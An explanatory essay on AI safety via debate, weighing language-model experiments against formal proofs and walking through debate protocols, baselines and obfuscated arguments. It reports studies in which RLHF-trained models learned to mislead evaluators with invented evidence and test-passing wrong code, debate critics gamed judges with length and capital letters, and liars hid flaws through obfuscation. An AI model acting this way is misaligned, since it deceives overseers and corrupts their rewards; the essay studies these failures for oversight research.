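# The case for language-model experiments over formal theory in research on AI safety via debate

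## What is AI safety via debate, and what is the disagreement about how to study it?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the winner receives a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a debater defending a falsehood would usually lose to an opponent who could show what was wrong with it, and that systems trained this way would therefore learn to answer honestly, even on questions the judge could not have settled alone. Researchers have since studied the proposal with proofs and with experiments, and they disagree about which should take priority.

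### Where human feedback runs out

Developers shape today's language models largely through feedback. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with an AI judge. Both methods can teach a model to be right only where the rater can tell right from wrong. Where the rater can't, they teach the model to produce answers that look right, which is a form of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward).

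Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed this in an experiment with human evaluators. They put small models through RLHF-style training, some on questions about long passages and one on programming, and paid people to check the answers before and after. Depending on the set-up, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Under one of the two reward schemes for reading questions, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. Although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, the reading models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and the programming model wrote partly wrong code that still passed the evaluators' own tests. These results are partly due to the study's design, which gave evaluators three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and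 the programming reward required only that the code pass the two simplest tests.

Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot do or check unaided (Google DeepMind also calls it "amplified oversight"). Difficulty is only one cause of the problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers well before the output is too hard for experts to understand.

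Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others without being able to perform them, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, an answer may have flaws that a person would miss but might recognise once somebody pointed them out. An alleged flaw may itself be bogus, and then somebody has to point that out too. If this continues, it becomes a debate between two systems, each criticising what the other has said, until they reach a question the person can decide.

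### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, both debaters see the same question and each states an answer. Neither is assigned the false side, and both may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum. Training uses self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself and learns to do whatever wins, much as the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Self-play also keeps the two sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

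The case for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, there is reason to hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at any Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone). Irving and colleagues also hoped that ordinary training methods could find such an equilibrium and stay near it, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. They regarded the central claim as something to test in each setting.

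"AI safety via debate" describes a game for human players that shows how one debater can expose another's lie. The two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters may lie, but each may also reveal a single pixel to the judge, and neither can fake a pixel. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed that the photograph shows a dog, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that a blade of grass would extend further, so there should also be green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Bob now needs another explanation that fits everything he has already said. The argument narrows until they disagree about one particular pixel and Bob has no plausible explanation for it. Alice reveals that pixel and wins,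 although the judge has seen no other part of the photograph.

Players settle most claims in this game without revealing a pixel. If Alice states a colour and Bob knows it is false, he can win immediately by revealing the pixel, so his silence amounts to admitting that the claim is true. The evidence that honesty wins here is thin, though. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that the honest player tended to win informal games, and that players usually had to slow down the judge's questions to be fair to the liar. Irving and colleagues left formal trials for later.

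A debate also leaves out most of the relevant considerations. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob counters with Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They never discuss other considerations, such as the beaches. The judge hears a single line of objection and reply, and a debater who abandons it halfway, say by switching to Hawaii, loses. Irving and colleagues compared this to Go, where the best first move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, yet one game between strong players is evidence about which move was best. The comparison holds only if the debaters are good enough to find the line of argument that decides the question, which is a demanding condition.

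### Training with debate and merely holding one

Debate in this sense is a way of producing a reward for training. Once training is over, the system can answer without a debate. This is different from prompting two finished chatbots to argue and checking whether a judge picks the right answer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) pointed out early on, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, that prompting can approximate debate but the full protocol needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other.

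Inference-only experiments, which prompt models without training them to debate, take less compute than training experiments and came first for language models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a large one, with about five million model calls, and states that it gives no direct evidence about debate as a training protocol. The theoretical guarantees apply to debaters that have been fully trained to win, and prompted models have had none of that training. Their results could make debate look worse than it is, because untrained debaters may argue badly, or better than it is, because they have had no practice at fooling the particular judge. Julian Michael, who led early debate experiments at New York University, said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that researchers had shown that supervisors can reach higher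 accuracy, but that the goal is to train models that are themselves more accurate.

"Debate" also refers to a third activity, in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote to get better answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this from debate before a judge, because oversight depends on what the judge can learn from the exchange.

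*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of debate training at Google DeepMind. One Gemini model solves a mathematics problem as the generator, then attacks the solution as the critic. A weaker, frozen Gemini model votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes go to the generator, the generator earns a reward of 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25, and both rewards are used to train the model that plays the two roles.

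### A theorem and an experiment in the same paper

Research on debate has included both theory and experiment from the start. The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes playing turn-limited Go perfectly. It also reported an experiment that used pictures of handwritten digits from a standard dataset called MNIST, because language models were then too weak for real debates. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its non-black pixels, chosen at random. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The liar had to name a false digit beforehand in one version of the game, while in the other it could aim for any wrong digit and switch during play.

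| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar free to adapt | Debate, liar commits beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The usually quoted jump from 59.4% to 88.9% compares two slightly different tasks. In the first, the judge sees random pixels and chooses among ten digits. In the second, the liar commits to a digit beforehand, so the judge chooses between only two, although the liar can try all nine false digits on each picture and needs only one to work. The comparison is cleaner when the liar does not have to commit, because all ten digits stay open. The gain is then 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. The order of play also mattered. With four pixels and a liar who had not committed, the honest player won only 51.0% of the time when it moved first.

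The debaters in this experiment were a search procedure, not trained models. Before each move, the procedure tried 10,000 continuations, with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore tested something close to the theorem's question, whether honesty wins when both sides play almost perfectly, but with a judge who makes mistakes. It left open whether training would ever produce such play. Irving and colleagues thought that much of the remaining work was empirical, and they also called for richer theory that covers judges who make mistakes and debaters with limited computing power.

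### Compared with what?

The simplest comparison is the direct-answer baseline, in which the judge answers without help. Many experiments create information asymmetry by letting the debaters see a text that the judge cannot see. These experiments can use two versions of the baseline. A judge without the text gives a floor, and a judge with the text shows what full information would have achieved. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead ask each judge for an opinion before and after the debate, and arrange for about half of the judges to start from a mistaken general belief. They can then count how many judges a debate changes for the worse as well as for the better.

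Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert, the consultant, is randomly assigned the right or the wrong answer and argues for it while the judge asks questions. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, with one adviser whom the judge cannot trust, and they doubled the consultant's length limit so that judges had as much to read per round as in a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary chatbot user is also in the judge's position, questioning one model and deciding whether to accept its answer.

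Consultancy is probably too easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that giving the consultant an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer makes for a weak baseline, since a real assistant may well be right more than half the time. They also ran open consultancy, in which the model chooses the answer it argues for. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another variant, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither advocate replies to the other. Any further gain from debate must therefore come from the replies. An earlier study of trained debaters had found double consultancy to be the strongest of its baselines. The choice of baseline can change how a result is interpreted. If debate beats consultancy but not direct answering, two advocates are better than one unreliable adviser, but the judge might have done just as well with neither.

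All these comparisons need someone who knows the right answer, which is awkward for a method intended for questions humans can't answer. Bowman and colleagues developed a way around this called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The experimenter picks a task on which a model's ability is between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the model and an oversight technique until they are confident in the results, and the experts check the results only afterwards. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound health advice from a model, and clinicians would grade the outcome at the end. If a technique raises non-experts to the experts' level, it might also raise experts above their own, but that is an extrapolation.

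In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with a dataset's answer key and had participants simply chat with a model. On specialised exam questions and on reading questions with a five-minute limit, the assisted participants beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Michael and colleagues adapted the design to debate, using people who had read a story as the experts and people who had not as the judges. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to non-experts who direct coding models.

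### Proofs first, or models first?

One way to study debate is to prove that honesty wins in an idealised game before relying on the game. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) takes this approach. If the side with the correct answer always has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time, there is a reason to think that training by self-play is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues build on similar reasoning in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) and list what it still needs, including evidence that training gets close to equilibrium and that human judgments are reliable enough. The other way is to run the game with real models and fix the problems that appear. When Kenton and colleagues began their 2026 training runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit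 of up to 150 words per critique restored the balance, but sometimes left critics without enough room to make their case. People who want proofs first worry that such a fix may last only until a stronger debater finds another weakness in the judge. Those who prefer to start with experiments point out that a proof about an ideal judge does little to reveal that a real one will favour long answers. Few people hold only one of these views, and Jonah Brown-Cohen worked on both the 2023 proofs and the 2026 training runs. The disagreement is over which kind of work should come first, how much effort each deserves, and what each can establish about systems that do not exist yet.

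## What do the advocates of experiment argue, and how strong is their claim?

People who want to put experiments first have made their case mostly in talks, progress reports and comment threads, a few sentences at a time. Their remarks fit together into an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The proofs that honesty wins a debate assume debaters who play optimally and a judge who is reliable.
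2. Real debaters do not play optimally, and real judges make mistakes.
3. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone which of these departures from the ideal will let a dishonest debater win.
4. Experiments with language models reveal the harmful departures sooner than any other method does.
5. Most of the effort that goes into debate should therefore go into experiments.

This is a reconstruction, and probably none of the people whose remarks support it would sign every line.

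### Optimal players and real ones

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) present the first two premises in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a progress report from the company's safety team. They note that the 2018 theorem holds for optimal debaters, but object that "our AI systems are not optimal, and we should not assume they are". An ideal AI's ability to refute a lie doesn't help if the AI people actually train can't refute it.

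Shah and colleagues wrote this while explaining why the theory needed improvement, so it isn't a call to stop proving things. Their example was the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy problem into so many hard pieces that neither side can feasibly find the flawed one. They then described the newer proofs of doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only limited computing power, and said that a stronger result of this kind would influence which protocols they tested. A year later, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented a protocol for two debaters with similar computing power. The first premise therefore describes the 2018 theorem better than its successors, because theorists have been giving up the assumption of unlimited ability. They still have to assume that training produces debaters who play the game well.

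Nobody disputes the second premise, but people disagree about whether only the judges fall short or the debaters do too. Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments in their 2024 experiments looked quite good and the judges were the weak point. Julian Michael, in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, thought models were not very good at judging or at debating. If only the judges are weak, the remedy is to train better ones. But weak debaters would make a disappointing result poor evidence about debate itself, because the honest side may have argued badly.

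Mistakes by the judge may also be tolerable. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, guessed that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. A biased judge who is willing to be corrected would end up less biased, while one who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed would end up worse. Debate would then work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. They called this an intuition and warned that the threshold might vary between questions or have a wide grey area around it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, have since reported a similar pattern among language models, with debate improving on consultancy when the judge was above a certain level of capability. If the pattern is general, the second premise can be true of a judge whose shortcomings do no harm, so the argument depends on knowing which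 shortcomings matter.

### What reasoning alone cannot settle

Irving and Askell made the case for the third premise early and at length. Whether a judge can tell that a debater is lying depends on the type of question, the judge's training and the rules about what debaters may say. We can't learn how these factors affect the judge from a theorem that assumes the judge is reliable. Irving and Askell asked, for example, whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, and whether practice improves judges as it improves forecasters. They also asked whether people judge calm, factual debates better than emotional ones, and allowed that the opposite might be true.

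One of Irving and Askell's own informal trials went wrong in a way they had not foreseen. Two debaters who knew theoretical computer science argued before a lay judge about whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal. The judge misunderstood the question and chose the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected a mistake that would have been easy to fix. For the next trial, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout.

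But they wanted experiments in which people, not language models, played all three roles, because debating in ordinary language was then far beyond any AI system and they saw no reason for research on judges to wait. AI systems can now debate, so that reason for leaving them out no longer applies. The question about human judges remains, though, and an experiment with an AI judge can answer it only indirectly.

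When they described their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues gave a reason to study AI judges anyway. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and people can't assess that much text quickly enough to supply a training reward. The researchers expect current AI systems to judge the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. AI judges are the right thing to study if that forecast is correct, but if people will still decide the debates that matter, the argument for experiments partly supports testing human judges instead.

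The third premise is also too strong as worded, because theorists can sometimes identify the departures that matter. Beth Barnes introduced the problem of obfuscated arguments after encountering it in experimental debates between people. Theorists then defined the problem precisely, and Brown-Cohen and Irving designed a protocol in which, under stated conditions, a debater who obfuscates gains almost nothing on average.

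### Do experiments find problems sooner?

There is good evidence for the fourth premise. When debaters can see a text that the judge can't, the theory suggests that debate should work about as well as giving the judge the text. Shah and colleagues reported in 2024 that prompted models fell well short of this. In the 2026 training runs, the critic tried to sway the judge by using bold type and capital letters and by insisting that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. It would be hard to predict tactics like the capital letters from a model of optimal play.

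But experiments can also miss a problem for years. In a 2025 comment on the post about prover-estimator debate, Irving wrote that experiments on scalable oversight since the original work had been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Because the problem didn't show up, few researchers studied it in detail. He wanted datasets designed to provoke obfuscation and more trials with human participants.

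Barnes agreed and was more specific. She wanted well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each question, and she wanted debate to count as successful only if it produced the right answer very reliably. Researchers more often ask whether debate beat some baseline by a statistically significant margin. That requires many examples, so they can put few resources into each one, and the examples end up shallow. This is a problem for the fourth premise. Language-model experiments are quick largely because researchers can run many short debates and score them automatically, and Barnes wants to move away from experiments of that kind.

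There is also a gap between the fourth premise and the conclusion, because what researchers learn from today's models won't help much unless it holds for later ones. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety team, told 80,000 Hours in a December 2025 interview that he thought researchers could study the difficulty of oversight in advance and make progress by trial and error. But he also said that the success of alignment methods on current systems was not much evidence about superhuman systems whose arguments people struggle to follow, because current systems don't yet pose that problem.

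In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) are more hopeful about the near future. They expect today's models to be fairly similar to the ones that will substantially speed up AI research, so progress on today's models has a good chance of carrying over. The two views are compatible if the aim is to align the next few generations of models. Even then, failures probably carry over better than successes. There is little reason to expect a judge that falls for a present-day critic's tricks to resist a stronger critic, but a judge that resists those tricks today may still be fooled later.

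### Is theory slow?

The claim that experiments find problems sooner is presumably a comparison with proofs, whose record looks poor at first glance. Five years passed between the 2018 theorem and doubly-efficient debate, and another two before prover-estimator debate. The proof that an honest debater can win under this latest protocol still assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts.

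Experiments with language models also took years, because researchers had to wait for models that were capable enough. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, recalled that his group hired human debaters because models had only just begun to handle the long reading questions it used.

Serious experiments are also expensive. Michael expects debate to need as much investment as companies have put into RLHF, including a great deal of human feedback, before it gives competitive results. He suggested that organisations with a lot of people and computing power might be best placed to do this work. If he is right, there is reason to spend more on experiments, but small experiments are also harder to interpret. A small study that finds no benefit would be weak evidence against debate, and supporters could always blame a disappointing result on a lack of resources. Michael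 said that it was tricky to reduce this risk in advance.

AI systems may speed up both experiments and formal theory. In extracts from the December 2025 interview published by Wiblin, Shah argued that research which finds and fixes faults in existing models is very similar to research which makes models more capable, so an AI that speeds up one should speed up the other. If he is right, AI should speed up experiments on debate as well.

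The same may be true of proofs, although that is an inference. The theorems about debate come from computational complexity theory, where a precisely stated conjecture gives an AI system a definite target. The objection that proofs take years weakens as AI systems become able to do more of the proving.

A different objection would remain, which is that much of the difficulty in debate theory is finding a statement worth proving. Barnes praised the work of Brown-Cohen and Irving particularly for formalising the problem in a way that made meaningful proofs possible. They listed two open problems. The first is whether stable arguments exist under weaker assumptions than a supply of independent pieces of evidence, which is a question for mathematics. The second is when people can find independent evidence in practice, which a proof cannot settle.

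However, proofs are easier to check than experiments. A program such as Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, although people still have to decide whether its definitions describe anything real. No equivalent program exists for experiments. At a workshop that the research organisation FAR.AI summarised in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis of the UK AI Security Institute warned that even well-intentioned AI research agents can produce plausible but wrong results that neither people nor other agents easily detect. Trials with human judges will still take as long as people need to read and think. If proofs and language-model experiments both become easy to produce, the main limit on debate research will probably be a shortage of good definitions and patient human judges. The choice between theory and language-model experiments would then matter less than it did in 2024.

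### The strong version and the moderate one

The premises support a narrower claim than the advocates' conclusion. They give good reason to run experiments first when the question is how current judges and debaters fail, but they don't show that experiments are enough or how much of the research effort should go to them.

The strong version of the argument is that researchers should "just hill climb on what works", in Shah's phrase. They would adjust the prompts, the judge and the rules, keep whatever raised the score and pay little attention to theory. Shah rejects this. He still broadly believes the original theoretical argument for debate and says that theory gives strong reasons to keep working on it. He thinks the disappointing results of 2024 showed what had to change for practice to match the theory.

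Those results also show a weakness of the strong version. Shah and colleagues could tell that debate had underperformed only because they had a theoretical expectation of how well it should do. A researcher with only a baseline to beat might have been satisfied with a modest gain. Hill climbing also requires questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers we don't know. Rules tuned on competition mathematics might work only there, and without some theory, researchers have little reason to expect them to work elsewhere.

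The moderate version of the argument is that researchers should put most of their effort into experiments and use theory to suggest protocols and explain surprises. Google DeepMind's team works roughly like this. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that their oversight team had put most of its effort, especially recently, into empirical work on various forms of debate, which it had not yet published. They described the prover-estimator protocol as the team's theoretical work. But this is one team at a company with its own frontier models and plenty of computing power, so its example doesn't show that a theorist at a university should divide their time the same way.

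Barnes also holds a moderate view. In a comment that began by praising the prover-estimator proofs, she said she was excited about more empirical work and "a bit less excited about pure theory work", but thought that a mixture of the two could help. She also thought the proofs should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for this kind of oversight. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the debate safety case with Buhl, questioned this and thought that many people who knew about the problem should change their minds. Barnes replied that the protocol did not solve the examples she had used to introduce the problem.

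She saw two broad hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice, which experiments could test. The second was that somebody might design a protocol that can tell when the debaters would know where a flaw was and when they wouldn't. That would take theory as well as testing.

In 2022, Bowman and his colleagues tried Ajeya Cotra's sandwiching design, which lets researchers study oversight before AI systems broadly exceed human abilities. In his 2023 talk, he said there was "a lot more turning the crank" to do. He wanted judges to reach a confident verdict only after seeing a fully satisfactory argument, and he was content for many debates to end undecided. His support for experiments depends on this goal, because a judge who follows the whole argument has less need of theorems about arguments too long to check.

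Bowman acknowledged that this approach fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. The original proposal was meant to cover such cases, but he thought open theoretical problems still prevented it from doing so. If those cases turn out to be central to safety, he said, researchers will have to work on the theory too. He also worried that human judges might have blind spots that no amount of training removes, and noted that this question seems to fall between established scientific fields.

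Shah objects to the kind of theory that people produce. In his keynote at the London workshop, he argued that many theoretical proposals are disconnected from how companies train and deploy models. He wanted theorists to choose problems that practitioners care about, make testable predictions, offer concrete solutions and take account of computing costs. He had told 80,000 Hours that his team was unlikely to use research that only improves understanding, unless it concerned a core problem, though he thought such research was still worth doing. His criteria are sensible for judging whether a company will use a result soon, but less suitable for judging a proof about systems that don't exist yet.

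One example of the kind of theory he has in mind is his team's work on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The team first argued that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a sufficiently hard task, so a monitor reading the text should learn something useful. It then tested the claim and found that models struggled to evade monitors on such tasks.

Prover-estimator debate meets some of Shah's requirements. Brown-Cohen and Irving conceded that the protocol as written may be too restrictive for a working training method, so they picked out features that experimenters could test separately. One is that the second debater only has to express reasonable uncertainty about where a mistake might be, not find it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute want theory to do more than suggest experiments, because a safety case like that of Buhl and colleagues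 needs grounds for believing that a system that does well at debate is mostly honest and will stay that way after deployment.

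## Do the formal results depend on ideal judges and debaters?

Theorists have replaced most of the 2018 theorem's assumptions about the debaters with more realistic ones, but they have made much less progress on its assumptions about the judge.

### What the 2018 theorem proves

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can decide only problems that are solvable in polynomial time. If one debater offers an answer with evidence, the judge can also decide problems in NP, the class whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Letting a second debater reply extends the range of problems further, as does each additional round. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question and both debaters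 play optimally, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse its memory, so the class includes tasks with exponentially many steps, such as simulating a physical process for a very long time, if the state at each moment is small enough to write down. The proof takes two lines because complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a game, which two perfect debaters can then play. The answer to the problem is "yes" if the first player can win whatever moves the second player makes, and a quick check of the finished game shows who won.

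Irving and colleagues gave the example of counting primes, and a small version shows how one check can settle a large claim. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that the two parts add up to it. Since the total is false, at least one part must be false too, and Bob picks it. Alice then splits that part in the same way, and this repeats until a single number is left.

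| Range Bob picks | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 (the original claim) | 7 | 6 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 alone | 1 | 0 |

The judge does four additions, notices that 15 is divisible by 3, and rules against Alice. If she had told the truth, every division would have been correct and Bob could not have led her to a false claim. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about all the numbers below 2²⁰⁰ takes 200 rounds. But Bob needs to know how many primes each half contains, and the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a range that size, more than any computer could perform.

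Irving, Christiano and Amodei described their complexity results as "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They meant the theorem to show that a weak judge need not limit what a system can learn. Barnes and Christiano later added cross-examination to the game. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The change strengthens the theorem but does not make its assumptions about the players more realistic.

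### A judge who is wrong 1% of the time

Suppose the debate covers the numbers from 0 to 1,023, so the tree of claims has 1,024 leaves. If the judge misjudges 1% of them, that makes about ten errors. Suppose one error is about 1,001, which the judge thinks is prime although it equals 7 × 11 × 13.

Either side can exploit this. There are 172 primes in the range. A dishonest Alice can claim 173, counting 1,001 as the extra prime and telling the truth about everything else. Bob keeps choosing the half with the false count until only 1,001 is left, and the judge sides with Alice. If Alice is honest and Bob is not, he can choose the halves that lead to 1,001, where the judge rejects her correct answer. The judge would be right 99% of the time on a random number, but a liar who knows which numbers the judge gets wrong wins every debate.

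Some debates are less fragile because each side chooses some of the branches, so an honest player can sometimes steer away from a leaf the judge would get wrong. But a judge with high average accuracy can still be misled, because skilled opponents won't pick leaves at random.

### How an obfuscated argument works

Even if the judge is perfect, the theorem's assumptions about the debaters cause a problem. Suppose Alice claims that a long, tangled program is correct. She divides the claim into 1,024 smaller ones, each about a small piece of the code. The program contains a bug, as any experienced programmer would expect, but nobody knows where it is, including Alice.

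Bob is sure that the overall claim is false, but under the 2018 rules he still has to point to the false half in each of ten rounds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that he can do no better than guess against an obfuscated argument, so he will reach the bug about once in 1,024 attempts. Otherwise he ends at a true claim about correct code, and Alice wins.

The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he insists that a flaw exists. If the program were correct, a dishonest Bob could also insist that it had a flaw without saying where, and the judge would see the same debate in both cases.

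An optimal Bob would find the flaw immediately, so obfuscation can't work in the theorem. Optimal play is the wrong assumption because obfuscation depends on a flaw being harder to find than to create, and optimal play removes that gap. Self-play won't necessarily close the gap, since Alice will improve along with Bob. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, thought that debaters would probably drift towards obfuscation in some settings, because it had arisen naturally in debates between people.

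### Doubly-efficient debate

The same three theorists had already avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by removing the tree. In outline, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob predicts what a person would say about each step and points to one that a person would reject. A person then checks only that step.

Obfuscation can't conceal a flaw in an argument here, because every step is written out and simple enough to check. Checking the argument therefore takes Bob an amount of work comparable to writing it. The honest side can win in polynomial time even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument grows. For a legal contract, for example, a person might read only a few sentences.

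The first drawback is the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared the requirement to asking a programmer for documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance. If each claim rests on 99 others and the argument is five levels deep, the full version has about 9.5 billion leaves. Doubly-efficient debate gives up the 2018 recursive debate's ability to follow a single path through such a tree. It also relies on debaters who can predict human judgments accurately. This is plausible for models trained on a great deal of human writing, but a proof cannot establish it.

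### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol brings recursion back and changes who has to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe each round as follows:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability that each subclaim is true, which may depend on the earlier subclaims being true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or correct.
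4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the next round begins.

In each round the judge checks whether Bob's new estimates fit his estimate for the claim above. Alice gains a reward if they are inconsistent in the direction she predicted, and loses the same amount if she predicted wrongly. If she called Bob's estimate correct, she gets nothing for that round. After the last round the judge decides directly whether the final claim is true and scores Alice the same way. Bob's score is the negative of hers.

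The stakes rise each round by a constant factor, the reward ratio *r*, which must be greater than 2. With a ratio of 20, the first three rounds are worth 20, 400 and 8,000, so a win in the third outweighs losses in the first two. If Bob is lying and Alice is honest, either Bob starts telling the truth in a later round, which contradicts his earlier estimate, or the judge reveals the truth at the end. Alice then collects a reward that exceeds everything she could have lost before.

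The tangled program shows what happens when Alice is the liar. Bob thinks the program has only a 5% chance of being correct, but he has no idea where the bug is. He can say that each of the 1,024 pieces is 99.7% likely to be sound, given that the earlier ones are. These estimates multiply to about 5%, so they are consistent with his overall estimate. Alice now has to say which estimate is wrong and in which direction, but she doesn't know where the bug is either, so her guesses are no better than coin flips and her expected reward is close to zero.

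Bob therefore wins without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that he can always do something like this. They constructed his estimates by playing Alice against herself and correcting the estimates step by step until she could no longer tell them from the truth. Bob needs little more computation than Alice to do this. The result, called soundness, holds on average, so Alice may still get away with a lie on a small fraction of questions.

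The opposite guarantee, completeness, means that an honest Alice can win. It holds only for stable arguments, which can't be undone by a combination of errors that are each too small to be worth challenging. Suppose instead that the program has no bugs and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. Each is wrong by only 0.3 percentage points, too little for Alice to earn a reward by challenging it, but together they make a correct program look 95% likely to be broken.

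The remedy is to support the claim with several pieces of evidence, none of which is essential. If three independent pieces are each 90% reliable, a majority of them will be right about 97% of the time, so the conclusion is more reliable than any single piece. A programmer, for example, might supply many tests instead of defending the code line by line. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that an argument has a stable version whenever the claims at the bottom of the tree are supported by enough independent evidence.

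It is easy to assume this independence when it doesn't hold. For example, three studies that use the same faulty dataset provide little more evidence than one. The protocol does not check for independence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that both safety and usefulness depend on it when debaters use voting to make an argument stable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies correlated evidence as a reason debate may not work on hard-to-supervise tasks, since no existing protocol has a good way to combine such evidence.

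The results still idealise the debaters in some ways. Alice and Bob must have similar abilities and know the same ways of solving problems. In the discussion under the post, Irving said that if Alice were a stronger or very different model, she might make arguments that she could navigate and Bob could not. Training must also reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob finds the best response to it. The reward ratio must be at least the inverse of the error that the argument can tolerate. A tolerance of five percentage points requires a ratio of 20. With that ratio, the last round of a ten-round debate would be worth 20⁹, or about 500 billion, times as much as the first, so a model would probably learn little from the early rounds.

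### Barnes's objection and the limit behind it

When Barnes said that prover-estimator debate did not solve her original examples, she was concerned about honest arguments. A judge can stop liars from winning with obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and Barnes had never claimed this was impossible. She was asking how to stop them without also rejecting honest arguments with the same structure.

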